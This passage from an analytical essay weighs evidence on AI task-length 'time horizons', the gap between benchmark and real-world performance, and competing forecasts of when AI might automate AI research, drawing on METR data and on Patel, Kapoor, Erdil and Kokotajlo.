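Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with task length. They found almost no rise between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counts doublings assumes that going from a week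 to a month is about as hard as going from a month to a year, but there is little evidence about how hard either step is.

A single horizon can also hide missing skills. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With enough retries, GPT-5 would have a two-thirds chance of finishing a project of six such tasks if they were all of the same kind, but only about a 9% chance ((2/3)^6) if they were of unrelated kinds. The horizon is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how diverse the project is.

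### The messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues recognized that their tasks were tidier than ordinary work. A program scores every task. No task involves another person or agent, few have a tight budget, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. The situation rarely changes unless the AI changes it. Ord points out that automatic scoring also matters for the trend, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Developers may therefore have improved their models fastest on the kind of task that METR could measure.

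To test how much this mattered, the researchers rated 104 of the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, worth one point each. The factors included whether the situation was novel, whether resources were limited, and whether the environment changed during the task. None measured how many skills a task required, though some messy features call for extra skills. Working with other people, for instance, takes negotiation or at least clear communication.

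Messier tasks had lower success rates than their length would predict. Each additional point of messiness reduced the average success rate by roughly 8%. But success rates rose over time at a similar pace on less messy and messier tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is encouraging for forecasters who extrapolate the trend, because it suggests that messiness delays progress without reducing its rate. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The score also combines novelty with 15 other factors, so progress on tasks that are messy for other reasons, such as limited resources, could hide a lack of progress on novel ones.

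A smaller experiment examined knowledge that people acquire on the job. The researchers gave real problems from one of METR's own software projects to the people who maintained it, to outside contractors, and to three AI models. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In one case, a maintainer fixed an error in five minutes and a contractor took 81. The models' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

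METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new employee or a freelancer. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a week of work for a contractor corresponds to two to eight hours for a maintainer. The experiment covered only a few problems, and the models date from 2024. But experienced staff do most of the work in a long research project, and much of what they know is specific to that project.

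### Judgement tasks and ordinary use

METR's later work found a clearer gap, with models performing substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to grade philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A useful new test has to measure something that existing tests miss, so designing one requires some novelty. The grading task needs little novelty,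 so the models' weakness there looks more like a missing skill.

A measured time horizon can also understate what agents can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote in March 2026 that agents had built a web browser and a compiler, both imperfect, that would have taken people weeks or months. The agents' measured horizons at the time were much shorter. Both tasks were very well specified, and thousands of pages describe how browsers and compilers work. A system's horizon may therefore be far longer than its average on familiar, clearly defined work and far shorter on work that needs judgement.

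The largest estimate of the gap comes from AI companies' records of their own staff's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from benchmark scores, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes in ordinary use. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

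Naam discusses the objection that some of the requests may be impossible. A few impossible requests can make an 80% horizon look much shorter. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's original model, in which the risk of failure is constant, this alone would make the 80% horizon look 3.7 times shorter. If 19% were impossible, it would look 18 times shorter. If 20% or more were impossible, almost no task would be short enough for the model to reach 80%.

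Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve. Success on tasks of a given length would then rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly. The company figures are better evidence than benchmarks of what AI does in practice today, but four months of data is weak evidence of how fast its abilities are growing.

### Adding time for the gap

A forecaster who accepts that such a gap exists can add time for it. The best-known attempt to do this accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that could do all the programming at an AI company much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. They first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take people about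 eight hours each and that METR also uses.

They then listed what a system at the top of RE-Bench might still be unable to do. It might fail on longer tasks or on large, complicated programs. It might depend on outside feedback, be unable to manage several connected projects, or lack skills specific to leading AI companies. They gave a range of times for closing each gap, and a simulation drew a time from each range and added them up.

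Several of these gaps involve diversity because they concern additional kinds of work. Novelty matters less because a superhuman coder runs experiments that someone else has chosen. The authors treated the ability to choose good experiments as a later milestone.

Adding up the times makes sense if the gaps close one after another. If developers work on all of them at once, the total time is that of the slowest one, as in the weak-link models of the economy. For example, three gaps that take six, nine and 12 months to close would take 27 months in sequence but 12 in parallel. Another gap always delays the date if the work is sequential, but if it is parallel, only a gap slower to close than all the others does.

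The group's next model, from December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. The change had little to do with novelty or diversity. The group's members have since moved back towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in November 2026 that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

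Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the AI 2027 scenario depends on the measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the speed-up of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found that the time horizons in the scenario were more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both can be right, because AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

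#### Two forecasters with one trend

Suppose two forecasters agree that the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026, that it doubles every 3.6 months on tests, and that automating research requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, on real projects. If tests and projects were equally hard, both would expect research to be automated after 5.6 doublings, in July 2028.

They disagree about the gap. If the horizon on real projects is shorter by a factor of *g* and doubles equally fast, the added delay is

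$$\text{delay} = 3.6 \times \log_2 g \ \text{months}$$

The first forecaster thinks research obstacles are mostly familiar and sets *g* at 4, which adds two doublings. The second thinks projects contain many obstacles unlike those in the tests and sets *g* at 32, which is close to Naam's ratio for OpenAI and adds five doublings.

| View of real projects | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Date |
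|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the tests | 5.6 | 3.6 | July 2028 |
| First forecaster: horizon 4 times shorter | 7.6 | 3.6 | March 2029 |
| Second forecaster: horizon 32 times shorter | 10.6 | 3.6 | January 2030 |
| Horizon 32 times shorter and growing half as fast | 10.6 | 7.2 | April 2033 |

The two forecasters differ eightfold on how well AI does real projects today, but their dates are less than a year apart because exponential growth soon makes up for even a large gap. If the second forecaster also assumes that the horizon grows half as fast on real projects, the date is more than three years later. The growth rate on realistic work therefore matters more to forecasts than the current size of the gap.

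The forecasters could settle this by testing AI on real projects twice, 7.2 months apart. A horizon that starts at 75 minutes, 32 times shorter than 40 hours, should reach five hours by the second test if it doubles every 3.6 months, or two and a half hours if it grows half as fast. The messiness ratings support the faster rate and Naam's internal figures support the slower one, but neither covers a whole research project.

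### Kapoor and colleagues on open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think that most forecasts of such automation rest on tests that a program can verify.

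Their own tests give agents long, open-ended projects, including AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. A publishable paper needs a result that is new to the field, and the agent also has to choose the question, run the experiments, interpret them and write clearly. The test is therefore demanding in both novelty and diversity, but we cannot tell from a rejection alone which of them caused the failure. One round of tests also cannot show that a gap is growing, because that would take at least two rounds with different models.

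Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models and harnesses, partly to get early warning of automated research. If similar reviewers accepted the agents' papers, that would be strong evidence against the chasm, but weaker evidence against the researchers' wider view that organisations and institutions will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found better ways to run them.

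### Patel on mathematics and AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the year's results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel writes that early in the year superintelligence seemed at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and a major reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

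Patel accepts that this progress favours problems with checkable answers, and quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel also argues that these abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians value a theorem largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody knows why it works.

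On this view, AI research involves less novelty than its results suggest. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to process long texts in parallel. AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A persistent system that combines ideas from neighbouring fields might find many such methods.

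This is a reasonable answer to the objection about novelty, since most of the year's results in mathematics also came from recombining known methods. It is a weaker answer to the objection about diversity, because AI research, unlike proving a theorem, involves building data sets, managing scarce processors, and deciding whether a small improvement will still help in a much larger model. Testing that can require an expensive training run.

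Patel does not think current models can do most jobs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats Patel's long-held view that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than ordinary office work, because so much of that research consists of well-defined problems. If AI kept improving on those problems for another year or two while training methods kept advancing at their old pace, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

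Patel also relies on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months studying this at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

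Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubled rate also refers partly to benchmark scores. If those scores overstate progress on unfamiliar work, so does the estimate of how much progress has sped up. The finding is still better evidence of AI's usefulness in research than a test score is, because Anthropic's staff were doing real projects. It does not show how much of their work AI could do without them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

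### Erdil on the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about what happens once AI does AI research. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use a fixed supply of processors and data so much more efficiently that each advance leads to more, through many orders of magnitude of progress. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years and thinks the evidence does not justify a higher estimate.

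This doubt is compatible with rapid growth in breadth. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop. He also expects it to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A system that could beat every game on Steam would handle far more variety than ARC-AGI-3 contains. Erdil still puts full automation 13 years later, so on this view, AI could have considerable breadth and skill with new games and still be unable to do much of human work.

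Kokotajlo expects the remaining weaknesses to disappear soon after AI automates AI research. One is that models need far more data than people do to learn something. If automated researchers solved that problem, a system could pick up a missing skill during a project, as a new employee does, and the gaps in its training would matter less. Forecasters who add time for each gap separately would then overestimate how long progress will take.

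Sustained acceleration from software alone would be the observation most likely to move Erdil towards earlier dates. Researchers could look for it by holding computing power fixed and measuring whether each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation did. If the gains shrank each time, Kokotajlo would have reason to expect a later date, even if every model set new records on METR's tasks.
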